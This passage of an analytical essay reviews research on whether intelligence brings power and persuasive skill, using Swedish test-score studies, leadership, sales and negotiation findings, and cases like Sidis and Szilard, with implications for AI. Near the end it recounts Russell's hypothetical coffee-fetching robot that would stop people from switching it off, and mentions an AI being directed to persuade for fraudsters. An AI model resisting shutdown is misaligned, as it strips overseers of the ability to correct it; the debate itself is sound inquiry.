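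Later researchers followed these children into middle age and found that, within the top 1%, those who had scored higher at 13 were more likely to earn doctorates, publish research and hold patents. This might be partly because higher scorers got into better courses and earned more degrees. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), Park, Lubinski and Benbow checked this by comparing participants with the same level of degree, from a sample of 1,586. Among people with doctorates, for example, those with higher maths scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

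Terviö cites research that matched Finnish patent records with army test scores and found that the share of men who became inventors also rises all the way up the scale. About 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median.

Brown, Wai and Chabris tested the threshold directly, across a broader range of outcomes, in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021). They used four long-running studies with a total of 48,558 participants in Britain and the United States to check whether a curve described the relationship between ability and later life better than a straight line. If ability stopped helping at 120, the curve should have fitted much better, but it hardly improved the fit. They found no point at which higher ability stopped being useful, and no sign that it became harmful.

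If IQ follows a bell curve, only about 65 of that study's 48,558 participants would have scored above 145, so a plateau that began there would be very hard to detect. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth provides more evidence about such people, but mostly about their work in science and technology.

So the evidence is against a threshold at 120, and for scientific output it is against one anywhere in the range researchers have been able to study. The Swedish plateau in wages does not necessarily contradict this, because the studies of gifted children and inventors measure what people of a given ability achieve, whereas the Swedish study measures how able people at a given wage are. The activities also differ, since solving hard problems is most of a scientist's job, while a very high salary may also depend on joining the right company in the right year.

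Chollet could fairly object that he was talking about impact, which patents and publications measure poorly. A patent may cover a minor improvement, and many papers get no citations from other researchers. Higher scorers produce more patents and publications, but these studies don't show that they change their fields more.

### Politicians and chief executives

Barak and Edelman's point about Swedish army scores comes closest to the everyday argument that clever people don't run the world. Few other countries have comparable data. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 people who stood for local or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010. They matched the men born between 1951 and 1980 to their scores on the army tests they took at 18 or 19.

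The army gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9, based on problems involving words, numbers, shapes and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed men who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score, which reflected qualities such as taking responsibility, showing initiative and staying calm under stress. The table gives average scores for 2011. The IQ figures are rough conversions based on the average and spread of scores among Swedish men.

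| Group | Cognitive score | SDs above average | Rough IQ | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | 0 | 100 | 5.3 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 0.42 | 106 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.58 | 109 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.68 | 110 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more staff | 6.7 | 0.84 | 113 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.89 | 113 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.00 | 115 | 5.9 |
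| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.21 | 118 | 6.5 |

Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled six elections between 1991 and 2010 and found slightly higher figures of 0.68 SDs for mayors and 0.84 for members of parliament.

This table gives sceptics some support. The average member of parliament has a cognitive score that would be ordinary among university students, and the average doctor scores half an SD higher. Academic economists score higher than every group of politicians on the cognitive test, but lower on leadership than mayors, members of parliament or the heads of large companies.

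But the same data count against the stronger claim that intelligence has nothing to do with power. Average scores rise at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Economists had given reasons to expect the opposite, since able people usually have more to lose by giving up another career. Privileged upbringings don't fully explain the pattern, because politicians also outscored their own brothers, by a margin 70% as large as their lead over the whole population.

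Swedish members of parliament have somewhat higher cognitive scores than mayors, even though Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential and prestigious than an ordinary member of parliament. Mayors have this standing because municipalities run schools, child care and care for the elderly, and spend about a quarter of the country's GDP. Some politicians have openly preferred to be mayors. The scores follow formal rank better than actual power, although the difference is small.

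An even larger study, *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018), used the army records of 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company (one with assets of at least $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test and 92% on the psychologists' interview, and was taller than 74%.

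Adams and colleagues then estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive. The weights were 58% for the psychologists' rating of personality, 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height. They calculated that one extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

Only 17% of the large-company chiefs were in the top 4% for cognitive ability, so most heads of large companies are not exceptionally clever. But exceptionally clever men were about four times as common in these jobs as in the population, which means they are still much more likely than others to get them.

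For every large-company CEO, more than 100 other men in corporate management had a better combination of intelligence, personality and height than the median large-company CEO but did not become one during the study. Adams and colleagues conclude that these traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient. High intelligence was not strictly necessary, however, since about 31% of the large-company CEOs had cognitive scores of 6 or below, as did three-quarters of all men.

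Pay was even less closely tied to ability. The median head of a large company earned more than 99.9% of the population, but the three traits together accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay. Among chief executives, pay rose with these traits in a nearly straight line with no obvious plateau, but the relationship was rather weak.

The same study comes closer than the others to measuring whether intelligent leaders change anything. Adams and colleagues looked at chief executives who moved from one company to another to estimate each man's effect on his companies' policies and performance. The three traits explained even less of the differences in these effects than of the differences in pay. The finding covers mostly able men running Swedish companies, and range restriction may have weakened it. Dal Bó and colleagues didn't look at results in office, and suggest the effect of able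 politicians on policy as a subject for future research.

No one measured persuasion either. Winning a seat in Sweden's parliament is a poor test of persuasive skill, because voters choose a party and the party decides the order of the names on its list. Since 1998 voters have also been able to pick out one candidate, but only a handful of politicians lower on the list have won a seat that way. Candidates hardly campaign for themselves, and at the local level most spend less than $600.

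A Swedish candidate therefore mainly has to win over the local party. Some may do this with brilliant speeches, and others by coming to every branch meeting for 15 years. The second route is plausible because 72% of the members of parliament elected in 2010 had served on a municipal council for the same party. We can't infer from an army test score which route a politician took.

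## Why are the most powerful people rarely the most intelligent?

Power depends on several things, and hardly anyone is extreme in more than one of them. Getting to run a country or a large company may take intelligence, charisma, ambition, useful contacts and a lot of luck. Someone well above average in all five will usually beat someone who is exceptional in one and ordinary in the rest. So the people at the top tend to be strong in several of these and are seldom the best in any.

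The most powerful people would rarely be the most intelligent even if every extra IQ point helped. So the moderate test scores of Swedish politicians and chief executives don't show that intelligence is of little use to them, and we can use those scores to estimate roughly how much it helps with simple arithmetic.

### Tall men and basketball

*Why the tails come apart*, a 2015 essay by Gregory Lewis, gives the best-known explanation of this pattern. The average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall. Many thousands of American men are taller than that and don't play in the NBA, even though height helps in basketball. Similarly, the tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time.

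Lewis imagines that wealth depends on only two traits, intelligence and conscientiousness, which matter equally and are unrelated. On a bell curve, for every ten people above +4 SD in intelligence, there are about 420 between +3 and +4 SD. The most conscientious of the ten will typically be about 1.5 SDs above average, and the most conscientious of the 420 about 3 SDs above. If we count everyone in the small group as +4 in intelligence and everyone in the large group as +3, the best total is about 5.5 in the small group and about 6 in the large one. The richest person therefore probably comes from the less intelligent group, because it is much bigger. The ten are still richer on average, so one of them would be the best bet for someone who knew only each person's intelligence.

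Another possible explanation is that too much of a useful trait does harm. Very tall players may be clumsy, for example. Lewis guesses that such trade-offs are common, but points out that for almost any pair of related quantities, the most extreme cases of one aren't the most extreme cases of the other. It would be odd if every pair had its own hidden trade-off. The toy example has no trade-off, and its richest person still isn't the most intelligent.

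Barak and Edelman argued that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of test scores, and they don't. A reader of their essay gave much the same answer as Lewis. If anything besides intelligence matters, selecting for it will lower the average IQ of chief executives, because the very cleverest people aren't much more likely than others to be charismatic or lucky. The reader thought more intelligence might still be an advantage at every level.

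### A worked example

Suppose that a country's top posts go to the most influential 1 in 1,000 of its people. Suppose also that the holders average 0.85 SDs above the mean in intelligence, like the heads of Swedish companies with at least 250 staff. Finally, assume that intelligence and influence both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship, with the same amount of scatter at every level. Statisticians call this a bivariate normal model. With everything measured in SDs, it comes to

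influence = *r* × intelligence + √(1 − *r*²) × everything else

where *r* is the correlation between intelligence and influence. "Everything else" combines charisma, ambition, contacts, luck and so on into one score, which has its own bell curve and is unrelated to intelligence. The square root is there only to keep the spread of influence at one SD.

We can work out *r*, the correlation between intelligence and influence, from the average intelligence of the post-holders. The top 1 in 1,000 on a bell curve begins at +3.09 SD, and the average within that group is about +3.37 SD (the height of the curve at the cut-off, 0.00337, divided by the share of people above it, 0.001). If the relationship is a straight line, a group that averages +3.37 SD in influence will average *r* × 3.37 SD in intelligence. The post-holders average +0.85 SD in intelligence, so *r* is about 0.25, and intelligence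 would statistically account for only about 6% of the differences in influence.

A person with an IQ of 130 is 2 SDs above average in intelligence, which contributes 0.25 × 2, or about 0.5 SDs, towards the 3.09 needed. The remaining 2.59 has to come from everything else, which has a weight of √(1 − *r*²), or about 0.97. The person therefore needs a score of +2.67 on everything else, which about one person in 265 has. Someone of average intelligence needs +3.19, which only about one person in 1,420 has. The person with an IQ of 130 is therefore a little over five times as likely to reach the top.

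| Intelligence | IQ | Score needed on everything else | Chance of a top post | Compared with an average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | +3.19 SD | 1 in 1,420 | 1 |
| +1 SD | 115 | +2.93 SD | 1 in 595 | 2.4 times |
| +2 SD | 130 | +2.67 SD | 1 in 265 | 5.4 times |
| +3 SD | 145 | +2.41 SD | 1 in 126 | 11 times |
| +4 SD | 160 | +2.15 SD | 1 in 63 | 22 times |

A person at +4 SD in intelligence is 22 times as likely as an average person to hold a top post, but such people hold almost none of the posts because they are so rare. A population of ten million would have 10,000 top posts and only about 317 people at +4 SD or above. Slightly under 2% of those people, or about six, would hold a top post, making up roughly one in 1,700 post-holders. Even if all 317 held one, they would fill only about 3% of the posts.

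For post-holders to average +3 SD in intelligence, in line with Barak and Edelman's expectation, the correlation between intelligence and influence would have to be about 0.89. Intelligence would then account for nearly 80% of the differences in influence. An average of +0.85 SD rules out a correlation that strong, but it is compatible with clever people having a large advantage.

The choice of 1 in 1,000 is arbitrary, but changing it makes little difference to the advantage. If the top posts went to 1 person in 100, the implied correlation would be 0.32, and a person at +4 SD would be 19 times as likely as an average person to get one. If they went to 1 in 10,000, the correlation would be 0.21, and that person would be 24 times as likely. In both cases, a person at +2 SD would be a little over five times as likely as an average person to get one.

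The same arithmetic explains why most brilliant people don't become powerful. At a correlation of 0.25, people at +4 SD in intelligence average only about +1 SD in influence. That is more influence than five in six people have, but far too little for a top post. About 62 in 63 of them never get one. Their odds of getting one are still far better than average, but someone who knows only a few such people will probably see no sign that their intelligence gives them power.

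Patel suggests that extreme power might correlate even less with the ability to handle abstract concepts than with height. But among Swedish chief executives, cognitive ability mattered more than height.

### Comparing leaders with one another

Intelligence seems even less useful if we look only at people who have succeeded. When Lewis first posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, under the name Thrasymachus, a reader pointed out that selection can make two helpful traits look negatively correlated, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. The reader's example was an American school that picks pupils by their total SAT score. Pupils who are good at maths tend to have good verbal scores too, but within the school the two scores can be negatively correlated, because a pupil with weak maths needed a strong verbal score to get in.

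In the worked example, intelligence is unrelated to the other factors, such as charm and luck, in the whole population. Among the post-holders, the correlation between intelligence and those other factors is about −0.66, because a leader of average intelligence must have had extraordinary charm or luck to get there, while a very clever one could manage with somewhat less. Cleverness doesn't reduce charm in the model, but someone who compared only these leaders might conclude that it does. Within this group, intelligence would also correlate with influence at only about 0.07, an extreme case of range restriction.

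One online commenter who had met several national politicians found all of them far more charismatic in person than on television, even the ones who had seemed dull. The commenter inferred that most of them were probably not extremely clever too, because few people have two rare gifts. If one person in 1,000 is that charismatic, one in 1,000 is exceptionally intelligent, and the two traits are unrelated, only one in a million is both.

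### When the factors multiply

The model so far adds the factors together, so enough of one can make up for a lack of another. That isn't always realistic, because even the most gifted speaker wins no votes without standing for election.

William Shockley, whom Terman's team had turned away as a boy, proposed a model of scientific productivity in 1957 that works differently. He had collected figures on researchers at Bell Laboratories and elsewhere, and found that most published little while a few published an enormous amount. The ecologist Brian McGill describes one of his explanations in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*. To publish a paper, a scientist has to clear eight hurdles:

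1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
8. persist with any changes the journal wants

A scientist's rate of publication is proportional to the chances of clearing each of the eight hurdles multiplied together, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈. A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at every hurdle will publish about 26 times as many papers (1.5⁸). But a scientist whose chance at one hurdle is close to zero will publish almost nothing, even with superb ideas. McGill concludes that it is better to be moderately good at everything than great at some parts and terrible at others.

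Made-up scores for three people show how adding the factors behind power differs from multiplying them. On intelligence, charisma, ambition and contacts, where 1 is average, one person scores 3, 1, 1 and 1, another scores 1.5 on everything, and a third scores 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Adding the scores gives each person a total of 6, but multiplying them gives the all-rounder about 5, the person who is above average only in intelligence 3, and the person with no contacts 0.

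Because the factors multiply, the value of extra intelligence also depends on the others. Doubling the intelligence score doubles the result, which is a large gain for someone who already has charm and contacts but no gain for someone whose other factors come to zero. Gwern's essay *Leaky Pipelines* adds that once someone has improved several stages of such a process, the remaining ones become a severe bottleneck. A brilliant mind that nobody trusts might therefore gain very little from becoming more brilliant, which is a better argument for sceptics than the moderate IQs of presidents.

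Still, people who lack one factor can succeed if someone else supplies it. Readers of McGill's essay noted that a scientist who writes badly can work with one who writes well. Politicians hire speechwriters, and a shy strategist can work for a charming candidate. The strategist's intelligence then has a large effect on the world, although anyone judging by a list of office-holders would credit the candidate.

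It is also hard to tell from results alone whether factors multiply. Shockley's skewed figures fit his model, but the same skew would appear if early success brought money and assistants that led to more success. This kind of feedback seems at least as likely in politics, where winning one office makes it easier to win the next. The multiplicative model is also closely related to the additive one, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. If none of the factors is near zero and their logarithms follow bell curves, the worked example applies unchanged to the logarithms, and the same people reach the top.

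### How far to trust the numbers

Influence almost certainly doesn't follow a bell curve. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of research on performance, found that the top 1% account for between 4% and more than 80% of the total, depending on the field. The worked example can still use a bell curve because it uses only people's rank in influence, and we can put any ranking on a bell curve. The more doubtful assumption is that intelligence relates to that rank in a straight line, with the same scatter at every level of intelligence.

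We can roughly check the model against the data on Swedish chief executives. It implies that about 18% of post-holders should be in the top 4% for intelligence, and the actual figure for heads of large companies was 17%. But it also implies that about 43% should score in the bottom three-quarters of the population, and only 31% did. The two groups of companies aren't identical, so we shouldn't expect a perfect match. Still, low scorers seem to be rarer at the top than the model implies, perhaps because people usually go to university before getting these jobs.

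The line might bend the other way at the high end. The Psychologist reports research by John Antonakis and colleagues which found that the most intelligent leaders scored lower on effective leadership styles, clearly so above an IQ of 128. If that also reduced their chances of promotion, the figure of 22 times at +4 SD would be much too high. We can't settle this with the army scores, because the highest of the nine grades begins below +2 SD and includes everyone above that point. The bottom rows of the table are therefore based on the assumed straight line rather than on observations.

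Like the correlations with education and income, this correlation of 0.25 doesn't show what would happen if one person became smarter. Readers of Patel's essay disagreed about this. One asked whether Donald Trump would be more effective with ten more IQ points, clearly expecting a yes. Another thought a smarter Trump would have been far worse at gaining power, because his appeal comes from instinct and he would have stopped to think.

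Some of "everything else" may also be part of intelligence in the broad sense. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, another essay on LessWrong, argues that much of what people call charm is social intelligence. An army test with no questions about other people would miss most of it. A test that included it might correlate much more strongly with power, and some of what the worked example treats as separate from intelligence would then count as part of it.

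The formula would put an AI with "an IQ of 1,000" at +15 SD in influence, but the Swedish scores provide no evidence for that figure.

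## Are more intelligent people more persuasive?

More intelligent people are slightly better at leading groups and at finding deals that suit both sides. But they don't seem to sell much more, or to win more from an opponent when there is a fixed amount to divide. Few of these studies isolate persuasion, since sales also depend on the product, and a manager's ratings depend partly on whether the manager is pleasant to work for. Still, leading, selling and negotiating consist largely of getting other people to agree to things, so success at them is better evidence of persuasive skill than income or a seat in parliament.

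### Leading a group

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for range restriction. Even at 0.27, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would rank higher on leadership only about 59% of the time. Judge and colleagues concluded that the relationship was considerably weaker than psychologists had thought.

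Seeming clever was more closely related to leadership than scoring well on a test. The correlation was stronger when other people judged the leader's intelligence than when a written test measured it. This may be because people expect leaders to be clever, and so give whoever is in charge the benefit of the doubt. For intelligence tests and other people's opinions of how effective a leader was, the correlation was only 0.17, according to Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*

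They suspected that the relationship was curved. If ratings rise with intelligence up to a point and then fall, the two trends partly cancel out, and the overall correlation looks weak.

### The communication gap

Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist who studied exceptionally gifted children in New York in the 1920s and 1930s, thought a leader could be too clever for the group. She thought the leader of a group of children with an average IQ of 100 would usually have an IQ between 115 and 130, and that if the gap grew beyond about 30 points, the other children would not follow, or would soon stop. A child with an IQ of 160 may use words the others don't know and invent games with too many rules. Hollingworth relied mostly on observing schoolchildren, who rarely try hard to adapt to an audience.

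*Intelligence and personal influence in groups* (Simonton, 1985) models mathematically how a person's influence depends on their intelligence. In the simplest version, people accept a leader who is better than they are at solving problems, so influence depends on the share of the group the leader outscores. That share is 50% for someone of average intelligence, 84% at one SD above average and 98% at two. More intelligence always increases influence in this version, but it adds very little beyond an IQ of about 120.

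A fuller version adds two complications:

- People can follow a leader only if the leader is no more than about one SD above them.
- Anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic.

The leader's influence is then the share of the group who can follow, minus the share who can criticise. If Φ(*z*) is the share of people who score below a leader at *z* SDs above the group's average, that gives

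influence = [Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

A leader at +1 SD has 34% of the group as followers and 16% as critics, for a net score of 18%. A leader at +3 SD has almost no critics, but only about 2% of the group can understand the leader. The best position is *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2 SDs above average. On Simonton's IQ scale, where one SD is 16 points, that is an IQ of 119 in an average group, and the best IQ is higher in a cleverer group. The ideal gap between leader and followers is between 8 and 20 points, depending on the version of the model, and it is smaller when the group mainly wants emotional support than when it has a task to do.

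More than 30 years later, Antonakis and colleagues carried out the first direct test. They asked subordinates, peers and bosses to rate 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. Each manager had between seven and eight raters on average. The companies' human resources departments chose the raters so that managers couldn't pick their friends. Of these managers, 171 also took a 12-minute intelligence test.

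Antonakis and colleagues guessed that the subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, and so predicted that managers' ratings would peak at an IQ of about 124. Ratings for good leadership, such as inspiring people or helping them with their work, peaked at about 120, and chance could explain the difference. The researchers also expected the most and least intelligent managers to score highest for bad leadership, such as being absent when needed, but found no such pattern.

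The study measured what the people around managers thought of them. Antonakis and colleagues stress that a very intelligent manager might get better results than those opinions suggest. In a University of Lausanne announcement, Antonakis adds that a very high IQ should be less of a problem in a strategic role, where others judge leaders mainly on whether they meet their targets.

American presidents may show a similar split between popularity and results. Antonakis and colleagues report that the brightest presidents won by the narrowest margins, and they quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's cynical remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". They also report that more intelligent presidents tend to do better in office.

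However, "intellect" can mean more than IQ. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) reports that experts' ratings of presidents correlate at 0.56 with a trait called Intellectual Brilliance, but only at 0.31 to 0.34 with estimates of IQ. The trait includes wide interests, curiosity and artistic taste, so it is much broader than what an IQ test measures. The IQ estimates are also shaky, because they come from a 1926 study that covered only eight presidents, and Simonton had to fill in the others statistically.

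### Selling

The only opinion of a salesperson that affects sales figures is the customer's. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Predictors of Job Performance for Salespeople* (Vinchur, Schippmann and colleagues, 1998) compared what predicts sales figures with what predicts managers' ratings.

| Trait | Correlation with managers' ratings | Correlation with actual sales |
|---|---|---|
| General cognitive ability | 0.40 | 0.04 |
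| Drive to achieve | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Potency (a forceful, energetic kind of extroversion) | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Age | 0.26 | −0.06 |

Of two salespeople picked at random, the more intelligent one gets the better rating about 63% of the time but sells more only about 51% of the time. Differences between territories, such as how rich the customers are, probably don't explain this gap. They would weaken every correlation with sales, yet the correlation between sales and the drive to achieve is 0.41.

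The high ratings are harder to explain. A summary by Business Psychology suggests that clever and older salespeople may spend time mentoring younger colleagues, which raises the colleagues' sales and lowers their own. Or they may be good at impressing managers, which would also be a form of persuasion.

Later research found more support for a link between intelligence and sales performance. *Drivers of sales performance* (Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal, 2010) reviewed studies from 1982 to 2008 and found that cognitive aptitude was one of five factors that clearly predicted performance. Knowledge about selling and the ability to adapt to different customers were slightly better predictors. But the review combined different measures of performance, including managers' ratings, so it doesn't overturn the finding about sales figures.

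Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had routinely overcorrected for range restriction, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from SIOP, a professional body for workplace psychologists. If they were right, the correlation of 0.53 between intelligence and supervisors' ratings in Strenze's thesis is probably too high, and the 0.40 for salespeople may be too. The correction matters much less for the 0.04, which is close to zero either way.

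### Bargaining

Negotiation experiments are closer to a direct test of persuasive skill, because the researchers decide what each side knows and stands to gain, and give every pair the same task. *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* (Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, 2013) pooled the available studies and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and several personality traits predicted how well people did. For decades, most researchers had thought that a negotiator's personal traits hardly mattered. The effects were stronger in real negotiations than in the laboratory, but they weren't large. *Individual differences in negotiation* (Elfenbein, 2021) describes the results on personal traits as "relatively weak".

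Whether intelligence helps in a negotiation depends on what the two sides are negotiating about. Barry and Friedman, in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, ran two bargaining simulations in the 1990s. In one, any gain for one side was a loss for the other, and cognitive ability played no role. In the other, both sides could gain by trading things they cared about less for things they cared about more, and more intelligent pairs achieved markedly better combined results.

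A more recent experiment found that intelligence was unrelated to negotiation results even when both sides could gain. *Sense and sensibility* (Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues, 2017) paired up 130 people, mostly students, and gave each pair half an hour to agree on an employment contract. One played the recruiter and the other the new employee. They had to settle eight issues, including salary and holidays, and earned real money according to the terms they got.

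The ability to recognise emotions from people's faces, voices and gestures did help pairs earn more in total, but the extra money went largely to the skilled person's partner. People who were good at reading emotions also struck their partners as more likeable and cooperative, but that doesn't suggest they were good at getting their own way.

One negative result from 65 pairs isn't decisive, especially because students vary less in intelligence than the general population. Schlegel and colleagues admit that their experiment could have missed a small effect, and the four earlier studies they cite all found a small positive link between intelligence and a pair's total earnings.

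The experiments suggest that intelligence helps people more in finding a deal that benefits both sides than in taking a larger share of the gains. A lot of ordinary persuasion consists of finding such deals, as when someone uses food to get a cat into its carrier. So these results support the sceptics mainly in cases where the listener stands to lose, such as fraud.

Some people seem to be reliably better negotiators than others. Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes research that found people perform at a similar level from one negotiation to the next. The differences may be smaller when the task is to change someone's opinion, since trained human persuaders differed little from one another in experiments in 2026. If people hardly differ in a skill, ordinary measurement noise can hide most of what intelligence contributes to it.

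### Are intelligent people harder to persuade?

Persuasion also depends on the listener's intelligence. In the 1960s the social psychologist William McGuire proposed that a message has to get past two obstacles. The listener has to take it in, and then has to give way:

chance of persuasion = chance of taking it in × chance of giving way

Intelligence should help a listener take in a message, but it also makes them more likely to spot its flaws. Suppose the least intelligent listeners have a 30% chance of taking in a message and, if they do, an 80% chance of accepting it. For average listeners both chances are 60%, and for the most intelligent they are 90% and 30%. The message then persuades 24% of the least intelligent listeners, 36% of average listeners and 27% of the most intelligent.

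Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood reviewed the experiments in 1992 and found this kind of peak for self-esteem, but not for intelligence. People of lower intelligence were generally easier to influence than people of higher intelligence.

This is some evidence against the idea of a communication gap. If failure to understand were the main obstacle, intelligent listeners would be the easiest to persuade, because they understand the most. But researchers usually write their messages so that ordinary participants can follow them. The review is therefore much better evidence of how people respond to a clear message than of how they respond to a brilliant speaker who makes no effort to be clear.

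### What explains the peak?

The peak at an IQ of 120 could mean that persuasive skill has a ceiling, that very clever managers don't suit their audience, or merely that they talk in a way they could change.

A ceiling on skill would make ratings rise with intelligence and then level off, as in Simonton's simplest model. In the study of managers, ratings appeared to fall at high intelligence, but the evidence for the fall is thin. Antonakis and colleagues fitted a parabola to the ratings, and a parabola has to turn downwards after its peak even if the ratings only level off. The managers' intelligence scores roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that only about 40 of the 171 scored above the peak and about ten above 130. Selection could also have produced some of the fall. If companies promote clever people who are good with others, the very clever people who remain in middle management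 will tend to be the awkward ones.

A poor match with the audience would explain a real fall better than a ceiling would. If the match is what matters, the peak should also move up when the group is more intelligent, which would not follow from a fixed ceiling. Antonakis and colleagues give the example of Sheldon Cooper, the physicist in the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, who on this view could be a leader if his followers were clever enough to appreciate him. But they assumed the same average IQ for every manager's subordinates, so their study can't show whether the peak moves.

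The mismatch depends on the assumption that very intelligent people don't simplify what they say. Simonton justifies this by arguing that simplifying sounds condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if leaders could simplify without putting anyone off, comprehension would stop mattering and extra intelligence would never hurt.

To see how much depends on this, suppose people can follow a leader up to *w* SDs above them, instead of one. The best position for a leader is then *w*/2 + (ln 2)/*w* SDs above the group's average. The table converts this to the usual IQ scale, with an SD of 15, for a group whose average is 100.

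| Widest gap the leader can bridge | Best IQ for a leader | Followers minus critics at that IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 118 | 19% |
| 2 SD | 120 | 57% |
| 3 SD | 126 | 81% |
| 4 SD | 133 | 94% |
| No limit | The higher the better | Approaches 100% |

A leader who learns to bridge an IQ gap of two standard deviations instead of one can have three times the influence, while the IQ that maximizes influence barely changes. So in this model, being easy to understand increases influence far more than a few extra IQ points do.

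People can bridge large gaps when they try. Parents explain things to three-year-olds, and good doctors explain a diagnosis to patients who left school at 16. This is easier with one person than with a crowd. A manager addressing a whole department has to choose between boring the experts and losing the trainees, but in a private conversation the manager can adjust to the listener. The finding that adaptable salespeople do better is consistent with this.

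So the peak probably comes more from a mismatch between speaker and audience than from a ceiling. Much of that mismatch is stylistic, but not all of it, because some good ideas have no simple explanation, like the AI chief executive's strategy that Barak and Edelman imagined. An honest speaker may then have to ask the audience for trust, while a dishonest one can give a simpler reason that isn't the real one.

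## Why do brilliant people often fail to change the world?

Brilliant people fail to change the world for several unrelated reasons, and poor persuasion is only one of them. Some never try. Others have a good case but can't reach the person who decides, or they present it to people with strong reasons to say no. An AI might share some of these handicaps but not others, so what a person's failure suggests about AI depends on why they failed.

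### Not wanting to

On 5 January 1910, William James Sidis, aged 11, lectured to the Harvard Mathematical Club on four-dimensional bodies. Norbert Wiener, a 15-year-old graduate student who later became a famous mathematician, thought the talk would have done credit to a graduate student of any age. Sidis took his degree at 16, taught briefly in Texas, and then gave up academic life. According to *William James Sidis, The Broken Twig* (Montour, 1977), he spent the rest of his life in badly paid clerical jobs that needed little thought, and changed jobs whenever someone worked out who he was. He died in 1944 at 46.

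Montour thinks Sidis was rebelling against his father, a psychologist who had used him to advertise a theory of education. In 1937 the New Yorker portrayed him as a broken man. But Harvard Magazine reports that his few friends thought he was content. He kept writing, and his works included a long novel about Atlantis and a two-volume history of America. According to American Heritage's *William James Sidis*, he told a reporter that all he wanted was to "run an adding machine".

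Sidis did no great mathematics because he lacked ambition, but he also failed to get the one thing he clearly wanted, which was privacy. He sued the New Yorker, lost, and appealed as far as the Supreme Court, which refused to hear the case. The magazine later settled a second suit, about factual errors. His intelligence was little help because his privacy depended on journalists and judges.

Cegłowski's Idle Words talk also describes a brilliant roommate who mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence gives an agent the means to reach a goal but doesn't supply the goal. They think people connect intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were social primates who used intelligence to gain dominance. Orangutans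 are also clever, but they live largely alone, and the females don't seek dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to have a survival instinct or a wish to rule.

LeCun later told the Financial Times that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate, Einstein would have been rich and powerful, and he was neither. CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous* quotes the remark. Einstein fits the argument because he turned down the presidency of Israel in 1952, though the post was mostly ceremonial.

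The usual reply is that an agent can seek power without enjoying it. A commenter in *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that even animals mostly seek dominance to get something else, such as food or mates. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point to LeCun with the example of a robot that cares only about fetching coffee. The robot will fetch coffee more reliably if it stops anyone who might switch it off first. LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to resist once it has delivered the coffee, that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that a second machine could police the first. These hopes are reasonable, but they depend on engineers being competent, whereas the original argument was about the nature of intelligence.

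The dispute matters less for persuasion than it seems to, because somebody else can supply the motive a persuader needs. Sidis could walk away from mathematics however much other people wanted him to continue, while a commercial AI system does most of what its users ask. If a political party or a fraudster tells it to persuade people, it doesn't need any ambition of its own.

### Not reaching the person who decides

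The physicist Leo Szilard tried twice to change what an American president did about the atomic bomb. The first attempt partly worked, and the second never reached the president.

In 1939 Szilard's warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb reached Franklin Roosevelt under Einstein's name and in Alexander Sachs's words. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in the United States, went to Einstein because Einstein knew the Queen of Belgium, and Belgium controlled the uranium mines of the Congo. Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, then offered to take the president a letter in person, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). Szilard drafted it and Einstein signed it. When Sachs saw Roosevelt on 11 October, he gave his own summary instead of handing over the letter, starting with the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Roosevelt was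 noncommittal until they met again over breakfast the next day, according to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a history from the US Department of Energy.

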